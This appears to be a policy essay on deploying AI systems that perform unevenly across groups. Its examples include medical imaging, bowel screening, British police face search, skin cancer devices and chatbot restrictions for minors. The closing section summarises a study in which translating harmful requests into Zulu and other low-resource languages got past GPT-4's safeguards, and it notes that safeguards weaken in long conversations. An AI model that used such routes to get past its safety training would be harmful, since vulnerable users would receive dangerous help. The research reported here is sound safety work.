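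The result depends heavily on how small B is. If the groups were the same size and equally prone to the disease, A would lose 50 diagnoses for each year of delay and B would gain 25 for each year that its better model arrived early. Bringing B's model forward by two years would then offset a year of delay, even with no extra priority for B. A regulator might reasonably expect the threat of delay to achieve that. This is another reason to be cautious about applying Vandersluis and Savulescu's conclusion beyond rare conditions, a limit they acknowledge.

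### Groups that may never be included

Some groups are so small that no developer will ever have enough data on them. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that patients in these groups may always depend on human care. They think the main danger is that someone will accidentally use an unsuitable model on them. When a developer could include a group, but at a high cost per person, giving priority to the disadvantaged means collecting the data even if the expected benefit is modest.

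Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare and the Problem of Declining Human Expertise*, raises a problem with relying on human care for excluded patients. If software takes over most diagnosis, doctors may gradually lose the skills these patients still need, so human care that looked safe at the time of release could get worse because of the release. In the two-group example, if clinicians came to find fewer than 60% of B's cases, even the first model would serve B better than they did.

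The evidence on lost skills is mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. Afterwards, the share of examinations without AI in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used detection software. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger in 28.3% of examinations before using it and 27.2% afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%. Less experienced doctors showed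 no significant loss either.

Neither study tests Feldblyum Le Blevennec's concern directly. The doctors in these studies lost the software's help with the same kind of patient they had already been examining. A dermatologist who rarely sees melanoma on dark skin, and now sees less melanoma of any kind, would face a different problem over a much longer period. Hospitals could reduce the risk by sending excluded patients to a few specialists, who would see enough of them to maintain their skills.

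### Groups that overlap

Real patients fall into many overlapping groups, not just A and B. Vandersluis and Savulescu note that the breast cancer tool might lack data on trans women and very young women as well as men. If a developer excluded the worst-served 5% of patients on each of five unrelated characteristics, it would exclude about 23% of patients. With enough such exclusions, a large part of the population would have to wait for the tool, much as they would if its release were delayed for everyone.

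Developers also have to decide how well a model must perform for a group before including it, and Vandersluis and Savulescu leave that open. Comparing each group with its baseline gives a clear answer in principle, but the overlapping groups are often too small to measure. Software that detects unfamiliar cases could exclude individual patients rather than whole groups, but it may miss the patients it is supposed to catch, so Goetz and colleagues recommend involving a person whenever the result directly affects a patient.

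### When the group can't be excluded

Selective release protects an excluded group only if the developer can keep the system from affecting that group, and not running the model on its members may not be enough. Suppose a radiologist reads X-rays in order of arrival, and a hospital introduces a model for adults that moves urgent cases to the front. If the model flags 30 adults who arrived after a certain child, that child could drop from tenth place to fortieth, even though the model was never used on the child's X-ray. To prevent such delays, the hospital would have to reserve some of the radiologist's time for children.

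The table applies each position to the two-group example. Where a position permits several options, the table gives the one that finds the most cases.

| Position | Model finds 60% in B | Model finds 75% in B | Model finds 60% in B, and B can't be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for equal performance | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Maximise total benefit | Release to A only | Release to everyone | Release to everyone |
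| Leave no group below its baseline | Release to A only | Release to everyone | Delay |
| Priority view | Release to A only | Release to everyone | Release to everyone, unless a case in B counts more than nine times as much |
| Vandersluis and Savulescu | Release to A only, with conditions | Release to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group | Delay |

The choice is hardest in the last column, where pedestrians usually fall. Consider a hypothetical fleet of driverless cars with a safety record similar to Waymo's. Over a distance in which human drivers would injure 93 pedestrians, one of them in a wheelchair, the fleet would injure seven, two of them in wheelchairs. Releasing the cars would prevent 86 injuries overall, but a regulator who refused to make any group less safe than it is with human drivers would have to keep them off the road, because one more wheelchair user would be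 injured.

Injuries to other pedestrians would fall from 92 to five. On the priority view, delay is therefore right only if an injury to a wheelchair user counts more than 87 times as much as an injury to someone else. Vandersluis and Savulescu advise delay whenever exclusion is impossible. Here, that would give wheelchair users almost absolute priority, the kind of priority they reject when discussing melanoma. They were writing about medicine, where the gain from a new model is often less certain. Their advice is easier to defend when the gain is small or the harmed group is large.

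A patient can refuse a diagnostic app, and Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest that developers could give some patients the accuracy figures for their own group and let them decide whether to rely on it. A wheelchair user crossing the road can't refuse the risk from a self-driving car. This lack of consent doesn't clearly favour delay, because delay leaves other pedestrians exposed to injury by human drivers, a risk they didn't agree to either.

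A car company can sometimes avoid the dilemma by excluding situations instead of people. If its cars fail to detect wheelchair users mainly at night or at higher speeds, it can keep the cars off the road after dark or limit their speed. If the failure could occur on any street at any time, the company must improve detection or slow the cars everywhere. If neither is enough, the regulator has to decide whether the injuries the cars would prevent justify the extra danger to wheelchair users.

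## Changing the threshold or the model for the affected group

A developer who can fix a model may not have to delay deploying it or exclude anyone. Some fixes make the model better at its task for the affected group, while others only reduce missed cases by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

### Retraining the model

Collecting more data helps if a shortage of data caused the failure. The team with the chest X-ray model could expect a large improvement from a few thousand labeled images of children, but more images would probably have done little to narrow the racial gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found.

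A team that can't get more data can give its existing examples from the affected group more weight during training. Wilson and colleagues did this for darker-skinned pedestrians, with little effect on the gap in detection between them and lighter-skinned pedestrians. Reweighting adds no new information, and a model that trains repeatedly on the same 50 children may memorise them instead of learning what pneumonia looks like in a child.

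Ordinary training reduces the average error across all examples, while worst-group training reduces the error for whichever group currently has the highest error. Suppose a hospital sees 9,500 adults and 500 children with pneumonia. Ordinary training produces a model that misses 10% of the adults and 40% of the children, or 1,150 patients in all. Worst-group training produces one that misses 14% and 25%, or 1,455 in all. The second model finds 75 more sick children but misses 380 more sick adults. If clinicians miss 20% of adults and 30% of children, only the second model misses fewer patients than they do in both groups.

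A separate model for children would avoid that loss for adults. The team could train the adult model further on children's images, so that the new model wouldn't have to learn everything from a small sample. The team would then have two models to test and update, and the hospital would need to know which one to use for each patient, which is easy when the groups differ by age but much harder when they differ by ethnicity.

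### Moving the threshold

Changing a threshold requires no retraining, though the team still needs enough cases from the group to choose the new value. Lowering it for one group, as in the X-ray example, finds more of that group's cases but also causes more false alarms. When false alarms are the problem, a developer can instead set one stricter threshold for everyone. This avoids sorting people into groups, but the system misses more real cases in every group, including those it already served well.

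No choice of thresholds will satisfy every definition of fairness if the disease is more common in one group. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in each of two groups. In the first group, 300 of 1,000 people are ill, so the model flags 240 ill people and 70 healthy ones, and 77% of its flags are right. In the second, 100 of 1,000 are ill, so it flags 80 ill people and 90 healthy ones, and only 47% are right. The model meets a definition of fairness that requires equal error rates, but not one that requires flags to be right equally often in both groups.

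The same conflict affects risk scores. A model's scores are calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% risk are really ill. Let *a* be the average score of ill people and *b* the average score of healthy people, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. This is the equivalent of equal error rates for scores. In a calibrated model, the average score across a whole group equals the group's prevalence *p*, so

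*p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which gives *p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so *p* must be too. The only exception is a perfect model, which gives every ill person a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0.

For decisions about treatment, calibration usually matters more. Suppose a biopsy is worthwhile only when the risk of cancer is at least 10%, and the scores are calibrated in both groups. Lowering one group's threshold to 5% would find more of its cancers, but the extra biopsies would go to people whose risk is too low to justify them. A separate threshold is easier to justify when the score understates a group's risk, or when the harms and benefits of acting differ between groups.

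### Levelling up in cancer screening

Abdulrahman and Trengove propose lowering a test's threshold for a group in which it misses disease too often, and accepting more false positives in return. They call this levelling up. Their main example is the British stool test for bowel cancer, which doesn't use AI. The test measures blood in the stool, and it finds fewer cancers in women because they tend to have less blood in their stool than men.

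In 2025, Britain used a threshold of 120 micrograms per gram of stool for both sexes, based on cost-effectiveness and the number of colonoscopies hospitals could provide. Sweden used 40 for women and 80 for men. The Swedish programme detected more equal proportions of cancers in the two sexes, but performed more colonoscopies that found nothing.

Abdulrahman and Trengove cite Swedish evidence that nearly 25% of the women who would have tested negative under a universal threshold had bowel cancer. That can't be true as stated, because very few people who take a screening test have the disease. The figure may be the share of women's detected cancers that the higher, universal threshold would have missed.

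They consider the risk small for women with false positives. In a trial where about 12,000 people had a colonoscopy, nobody died or suffered a perforated bowel within 30 days. In Britain, specialist nurses also check that patients are fit enough for the procedure.

A shortage of colonoscopies is a more serious obstacle. Britain could make detection more equal without more colonoscopies by raising the threshold for men, but Abdulrahman and Trengove reject this as levelling down. If the number of colonoscopies is fixed, however, lowering the threshold for women also leaves fewer for men. If 1,000 colonoscopies would find 30 cancers among men near the threshold and 20 among women near it, giving them to the women would narrow the gap but miss ten more cancers. The case for lowering the threshold for women is therefore strongest when the health service can pay for more colonoscopies.

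The case for a lower threshold for women would be stronger with evidence that a woman with, say, 60 micrograms has the same chance of cancer as a man with 100. Lower detection rates in women don't establish this equivalence.

Abdulrahman and Trengove don't recommend the method for every biased test. They set these conditions:

- An analysis by subgroup has shown that the test underdiagnoses the group.
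- The team understands what happens to people who get a false positive, which can vary between hospitals using the same test.
- The follow-up procedure carries little risk and finding the disease brings a large benefit.
- A person checks positive results before the patient undergoes anything risky.
- The health service keeps reviewing the threshold. Bowel cancer, for instance, is becoming more common in younger people and less common in men.

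Abdulrahman and Trengove apply these conditions to software that reads mammograms. One commercial model wrongly marked areas as suspicious more often in Black patients' images. They suggest that a deliberately higher false positive rate could be acceptable if the software had previously missed more cancers in Black patients. British screening already requires two readers, with a third if necessary, and a specialist review before any biopsy. But the study they cite examined negative mammograms, so it can't show whether the software also finds more cancers when it flags more images. If it doesn't, levelling up gives these patients more false alarms and no benefit.

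Adjusting by race is more controversial than adjusting by sex. Abdulrahman and Trengove accept it when it improves care for a group the health system has failed, provided nobody presents race as an innate biological difference. An adjustment in the wrong direction can harm the group. American laboratories used to report better kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood result, which could delay a transplant. In 2021, kidney specialists recommended abandoning that adjustment.

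### The Police National Database

British police faced the opposite problem, too many false positives for some groups, and briefly tried a stricter threshold for everyone. Their Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and an algorithm from the company Cognitec compares it with the stored photographs. The officer sees those that score above a threshold. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the algorithm that police run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

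The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports two measures from a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone not in the database that still return a match above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this rate was 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone in the database that return the right person. The table converts both into errors per 10,000 searches.

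| Threshold | False matches: Black | False matches: Asian | False matches: white | Right person missed: Black | Right person missed: Asian | Right person missed: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5,100 | 4,370 | 1,160 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 550 | 400 | 4 | 80 | 60 | 130 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 320 | 80 | 310 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,310 | 210 | 870 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes every false match in the test, but the algorithm then fails to identify 13% of Black people who are in the database, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. On these images, 0.85 looks like a good compromise.

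The figure for Black subjects combines very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate for white subjects is very uncertain. Its standard error is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that a single volunteer accounted for all the false matches in that group. The gap between white subjects and the other two groups is too large to be due to chance, but the ratio of more than 100 to one between Black and white subjects could easily be wrong.

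A false match harms someone in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the security footage, by making them a possible suspect. At a threshold of 0.8, 10,000 searches for people not in the database would produce about 55 false matches if those people had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales from 2020 to 2022. About 54 of the false matches would come from the 1,750 searches for Asian or Black people.

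We can't work out from these numbers how many false matches police get in practice. The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives the algorithm more chances to find a lookalike. Images from security cameras are also often much worse than the volunteers' photographs.

### Why police reversed the change

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

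The stricter threshold protected people in the database, especially Black women, from becoming suspects by mistake, but it protected victims and the public less because it gave investigators fewer chances to identify an offender. At 25,000 searches a month, switching to the stricter threshold would have cut the number of searches that returned a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500.

But that number includes both correct and false matches, so it can't show how many offenders the police would have failed to identify. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of correct matches. The much larger fall in practice could mean that correct matches score lower on poor images, that many of the lost matches were false, or both. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland searched the database 3,813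 times in 2023–24 and got 57 positive matches or leads, or 1.5% of searches. Most possible matches therefore probably don't produce a lead, although forces may record their results differently.

To choose well, the council needed to know how many correct identifications each threshold would lose and how many innocent people it would spare. It could have estimated both by running a sample of solved cases at several thresholds. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

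Neither the Home Office nor the council would say which threshold is now in use, but the Home Office says that at the police's setting, the algorithm finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. On the test images, that rate would require a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

Police have kept a stricter common threshold for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for wanted people. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy describes tests in which the system used by London's police produced very few false positives at thresholds of 0.6 or above, with no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Home Office has adopted a recommended threshold of 0.64, but that police can lower it without a judge's approval. The live system uses a different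 algorithm, so its thresholds aren't comparable with those in the table.

### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia for searching stored images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same images. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm identified the right person in all 3,513 searches for someone in the database and returned no false matches. A better model can therefore remove a conflict that no threshold could resolve for the old one, at least on good photographs.

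Differences between groups reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, the new algorithm found 97.4% of Asian subjects, 95.2% of white subjects and 92.5% of Black subjects. Even a test with no errors leaves the true error rate uncertain. About 1,100 of the searches for someone not in the database would have involved Black volunteers, and finding no false matches in that many searches is consistent with a true rate of up to 35 per 10,000. But those searches involved only 111 people, so if photographs of the same person tend to give the same result, the true rate could be as high as 330 per 10,000.

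The Home Office initially expected to introduce the new algorithm in 2026, but in November of that year its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said the algorithm would be available to forces from 2027. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, says a police inspectorate report published that month found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. More than two years after learning of the bias, police had not replaced the algorithm or, as far as the public knows, restored the stricter threshold.

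The Home Office also announced plans to require independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a police force that breaks the rules from using the technology. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks how national technical standards will emerge and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. Standards for thresholds will be particularly important because an algorithm can pass a bias test at one threshold and fail at another.

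### When the law allows different thresholds

Police could have set a stricter threshold only for searches involving the groups with the most false matches. But officers would have had to guess the race and sex of a person in a blurred image, and the policy would probably have been unlawful.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Except for age, an organisation generally can't defend direct discrimination by showing that it had a good reason. A single threshold that puts one group at a disadvantage may instead be indirect discrimination, which is lawful if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Police would therefore have to show that the extra identifications justify the extra false matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London force's use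 of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and would be unlikely to succeed in court.

The Act leaves more room for different thresholds in medicine. Comparisons under the Act must be between people whose circumstances are not materially different, and a health service could argue that men's and women's circumstances do differ because a cancer leaves different amounts of blood in their stool. The Act also allows proportionate "positive action" to overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. Either argument might support a lower bowel-screening threshold for women, but a hospital would need evidence that the lower threshold helps them.

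Whether American law allows different thresholds for different groups depends heavily on the setting. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct a biased test. Doctors, by contrast, routinely use different normal ranges for men's and women's blood tests. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider reoffending scores from COMPAS that took a defendant's sex into account, because including sex made the predictions more accurate. A public hospital that set thresholds by race would face a much stricter constitutional test. It would have to show that it had a compelling reason and that no less discriminatory method would work.

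A developer can sometimes adjust for the cause of the failure instead of the group. For example, a skin cancer model could use a different threshold for low-contrast images, whatever the patient's ethnicity. The adjustment might still affect some ethnic groups more than others, but the developer could defend it as a response to a measured property of the image.

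## Restricting which people a system is used on

If neither retraining nor a new threshold fixes a failure, a developer can restrict who the system is used on. Medical regulators have long set such limits. Chatbot companies began restricting children's use much more tightly in 2025, but they must also work out which users are children.

### How a label limits a medical device

A medical device's intended use is its general purpose, and its indications name the condition and the patients it is for. Contraindications name situations in which nobody should use the device because the risk outweighs any likely benefit. Limitations and warnings call for care without forbidding use. A manufacturer whose device works badly for some patients can leave them out of the indications, add a contraindication, or only mention that the evidence is weak. When there is too little data on a group to judge performance,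 Lee and colleagues prefer a narrower intended use over a generic statement of limitations.

In the United States, these limits apply more strictly to manufacturers than to doctors. A company may promote a device only for the indications the FDA has accepted, and needs new evidence to extend them. But federal law lets doctors use a legally marketed device on other patients. This off-label use is sometimes good care, especially when no device exists for those patients.

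The FDA can also restrict who operates a device. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, March 2026) eased the approval route for skin cancer software used by dermatologists and other doctors with similar training. The order doesn't cover general screening, and the FDA noted that it had not authorised any phone or web app for the public to check their own skin.

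The same order ties approval to further study. Manufacturers must test their devices across ages, body sites and skin types, and the label must name any group for which the device has not been validated. They must also collect data after launch unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is sufficient. The FDA expects these data to help with groups in which skin cancer is rare.

The FDA's outside advisers had discussed this arrangement in 2022. They wanted studies to include all skin types but accepted that some data could come after launch. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, they worried that companies might lose motivation to collect data from darker-skinned people once their products were on sale. Most of the advisers also thought there was too little information to set suitable controls for these devices, but the FDA disagreed.

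### DermaSensor

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines white light on a mole or other skin lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. It displays "Investigate Further" for a positive result and "Monitor" for a negative one. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient to one.

Innolitics' *DEN230008*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, sets out the limits on the device's use. The patient must be at least 40, and the doctor must already find the lesion suspicious. Doctors should not use the device on palms, soles, ears, scars or tattoos, under nails, or within a centimetre of the eye, among other places.

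In the main study, doctors scanned 1,579 lesions on 1,005 patients and then had every lesion biopsied. DermaSensor detected 95.5% of the 224 high-risk lesions, compared with 83.0% for the primary care doctors. But it correctly identified only 20.7% of the harmless lesions, compared with 54.2% for the doctors.

In a separate test, 77 primary care doctors decided from photographs of lesions whether to refer each patient, and could change their decision after seeing DermaSensor's result. The table gives the melanoma results from both studies. The device's figures include severely abnormal moles.

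| Patients | Found by the device alone | Found by doctors without the device | Found by doctors with the device | Lesions shown to doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42 of 48 | 68.8% | 75.4% | 25 |
| Aged 40 or over | 37 of 41 | 69.9% | 78.4% | 21 |
| Under 40 | 5 of 7 | 63.3% | 60.1% | 4 |
| Skin type IV | 4 of 5 | 72.7% | 57.8% | 2 |
| Skin type V | 5 of 6 | 45.5% | 48.1% | 3 |
| Skin type VI | 1 of 1 | Not tested | Not tested | 0 |

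The skin types come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (always burns, never tans) to VI (never burns). Doctors found fewer melanomas with the device than without it in patients under 40 and in patients with type IV skin. The numbers are tiny, and a single misleading result could explain the whole drop for type IV.

DermaSensor's indications exclude people under 40 but not people with darker skin. Among patients with skin types IV to VI, the device found 10 of the 12 melanomas and primary care doctors found 8, which the FDA considered suggestive of a margin of safety. The FDA was right to compare the device with the doctors, but a difference of two cases in 12 is very weak evidence. If the device and the doctors were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance at least half the time.

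The label cautions that there is less data on melanoma in people with skin types IV to VI, but it does not exclude them. It advises doctors to base referrals for suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on their own clinical concern. A doctor who follows this advice won't drop a referral because of a "Monitor" result, so the device can add referrals but shouldn't prevent any. This mild form of mitigated deployment depends entirely on the doctor remembering the advice.

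"Skin types IV to VI" also covers a wide range of people. They made up 276 of the study's 1,005 participants, but only 18 participants had type VI skin and only seven identified as Black. The algorithm's training data had even less variety. Of the 700 entries with a recorded skin type, 11 were type V or VI.

### What the post-market study can find out

The FDA required the manufacturer to test DermaSensor further after launch. According to The Hospitalist, the patients must represent the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* describes a study of 396 patients aged 40 or over with a lesion that might be melanoma. Patients of any ethnic group can take part, but the entry lists no minimum number with darker skin. MediFind's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists the expected completion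 date as September 2027, more than three and a half years after the FDA authorised the device.

The study is probably too small to settle the question. In the main study's analysis of melanoma in patients aged 40 or over, 10 of 783 lesions were melanomas on skin types IV to VI. At that rate, 396 patients with one lesion each would provide about five more melanomas. The company would need about 50 to estimate the device's sensitivity on darker skin to within 10 percentage points, which would mean recruiting around 1,500 patients with darker skin and suspicious lesions.

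A condition on approval should require a study and specify how many cases the company must collect from the affected group. Without a required number, the company could complete the study on time and know little more about the group than it did at launch.

### DERM and the second reading

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses a tool called DERM, made by Skin Analytics. A GP refers an adult with a suspicious lesion, and a nurse or photographer photographs it using a phone with a magnifying lens. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a doctor seeing the image. If it flags possible cancer or a pre-cancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the case. A missed cancer is therefore more dangerous with DERM than with DermaSensor, which a doctor always uses alongside their own examination.

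The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on treatments and technology. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. During that time, a healthcare professional should review the case of anyone with black or brown skin. NICE left these recommendations unchanged when it last reviewed them in March 2026.

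The restriction exists because evidence on dark skin is lacking, not because anyone has shown that DERM performs worse on it. In the company's data, DERM found 97% of cancers overall and missed none in people with skin types V and VI. But NICE's committee thought there was too little data on those skin types. In two of the main studies, 0% and 1% of the participants had black skin.

NICE lists accuracy on black and brown skin as essential evidence, without which it can't recommend DERM for routine use. This evidence will be hard to collect. British dermatology departments receive about 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are for urgent suspected skin cancer, and 6% of those turn out to be cancer, or roughly 43,000 cases. Fewer than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people, so there would be at most about 216 such cases a year nationwide. DERM would have to assess about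 125 of them without missing any to show that it misses no more than 3%, its overall miss rate.

The second reading probably makes DERM safer, but it can also reduce discharges. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM suggested. At a hospital that uses DERM automatically, patients with black or brown skin may therefore stay on the urgent pathway more often than white patients with similar harmless lesions. In effect, they get something close to the existing remote dermatology service, while other patients may be discharged sooner.

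That baseline isn't very good, because doctors often diagnose skin cancer late in people with dark skin. A reviewer who has seen few melanomas on dark skin may overrule the software when it is right, as well as catch its mistakes. NICE has asked for data on DERM with and without a reviewer, which should help show whether the reviewer improves results for this group.

### Exclusions that overlap with race

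Neither tool is suitable for lesions on the palms or soles. These exclusions are based on body part, but they affect some ethnic groups more than others. NICE reports that Black and Asian people are more likely to have lesions in these places, and that such lesions carry a higher risk of cancer. In Britain, patients with these lesions usually go straight to a dermatologist, which is a good alternative if the wait is short. About a quarter of all lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM for one reason or another.

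Skin type is also an awkward way to sort patients. NICE describes types I to III as white skin and requires a second reading for types V and VI, which leaves type IV in neither category. DermaSensor's caution starts at type IV, so a patient with type IV skin would come under the caution in the US but might not get a second reading in England. A hospital could avoid this uncertainty by requiring a second reading for type IV too, though this would take more staff time.

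### When users go beyond the limits

Hospitals can't assume that everyone will follow a second-reading rule. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) requires the company to report any new safety concerns and allows NICE to withdraw its guidance if data collection falls behind. These powers cover the company's evidence and don't stop a busy hospital from skipping the second reading. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that NICE's safety measures are guidance only and open to local decision. Hospitals also have a financial reason to skip the second reading, because Skin Analytics charges £30 for a DERM assessment and another £17 if its own dermatologist checks the case.

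DermaSensor's manufacturer ran a simulated test of whether users understood the device's limits, and all 30 participants could identify its indications and contraindications. Half were nurses or physician assistants, although the label restricts the device to physicians. The test showed that people can understand the limits when asked about them, but not whether they would follow them when seeing a worried 35-year-old patient, who is below the device's age limit.

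There is little direct evidence of how often doctors use AI devices off-label, but off-label use of other medical devices can be common when children have few alternatives. Sutherell, Hirsch and Beekman reported in 2010 that doctors at an American children's hospital used an approved device off-label in 63% of 473 patients who had heart procedures. Many of these uses were probably the best care available, since manufacturers had tested few devices in children.

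The same pressure applies to AI, because manufacturers make few AI devices for children. A children's hospital that wants such software may find only an adult product. The adult chest X-ray software described earlier often misses a collapsed lung in babies, and a radiologist who had seen it work well on teenagers could easily trust it too much with a baby.

Software can enforce an age limit more reliably than a label can. X-ray files normally include the patient's date of birth, so the program can refuse to analyse a child's image, or show a warning that the doctor has to override. An override lets doctors use the program off-label and gives the hospital a record of how often they do. A limit based on skin type is harder to enforce because somebody has to assess and record the patient's skin type first.

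### Minors and chatbots

Chatbot companies usually don't know their users' ages. Many services ask for a date of birth at registration, but a 13-year-old can easily make one up.

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, including romantic companions. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued the company. That December, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers with stricter filters. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. The company acknowledged concerns that these conversations might affect teenagers badly even if its filters worked perfectly.

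Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. Character.AI used its own age-estimation model and checks by an outside firm to identify teenage users. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits from several families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The settlements did not establish whether the chatbot had caused the deaths and injuries.

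OpenAI chose to change how ChatGPT behaves for minors instead of barring them from it. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. The same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. This failure depends on the length of the conversation and can affect users of any age, so identifying teenagers would not fix it.

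OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 and began introducing age prediction in January 2026. Its model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the hours the person is active and the age they gave. Users it classifies as minors get a version with less graphic violence, no sexual or romantic role play, and stricter limits on content about self-harm and extreme dieting. When the company isn't confident of someone's age, it applies the restricted version. Adults who get the restricted version by mistake can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

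### The cost of guessing who belongs

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors, and the company restricts every user its detector flags as a minor. The detector catches 90% of the minors, or 90,000, and misses 10,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the adults, or 45,000, so a third of the restricted users shouldn't be restricted. The table shows what might happen if the company made the detector stricter or more lenient.

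| Detector setting | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 75% of minors, flags 1% of adults | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Catches 90% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Catches 97% of minors, flags 15% of adults | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

At the middle setting, if the company lets people prove their age and 80% of the wrongly flagged adults do so, only 9,000 of them remain restricted. But if 5% of the flagged minors get through by using someone else's face or documents, another 4,500 minors will reach the adult version. Verification also requires 36,000 adults to hand over a selfie or an identity document because of the company's mistake, and some of those who refuse will have good reasons for wanting privacy.

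The right threshold for treating a user as a minor depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the restricted version is nearly as useful to adults as the full one, a company can reasonably restrict many adults by mistake to protect a few thousand more minors. If the restricted version refuses to discuss sexual health or domestic violence, restricting people does much more harm, to teenagers as well as adults.

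Guessing which users are in crisis is even harder because there are far fewer of them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a population of 1,000,000 would include 1,500 such users. A detector with the same error rates as the age detector would flag 1,350 of them and about 50,000 others, so 97% of its flags would be wrong.

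A company could show a crisis line number to everyone such a detector flagged, because an unnecessary suggestion does little harm. It could not sensibly close all their accounts or call the police about them all. Cutting off someone who really is in crisis could also make things worse if they have nobody else to talk to at that moment. For this group, changing how the chatbot responds is usually better than excluding them.

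OpenAI reported progress with that approach. By its own assessment, an updated GPT-5 model gave the desired response in 91% of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose difficult conversations on purpose, so the other 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Languages with weaker safeguards

Safeguards may also work poorly for users who write in less common languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into several languages and sent them to GPT-4. It gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try several less common languages succeeded with 79% of the requests. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures don't describe current chatbots, but they show how poorly safety training in English can carry over to other languages.

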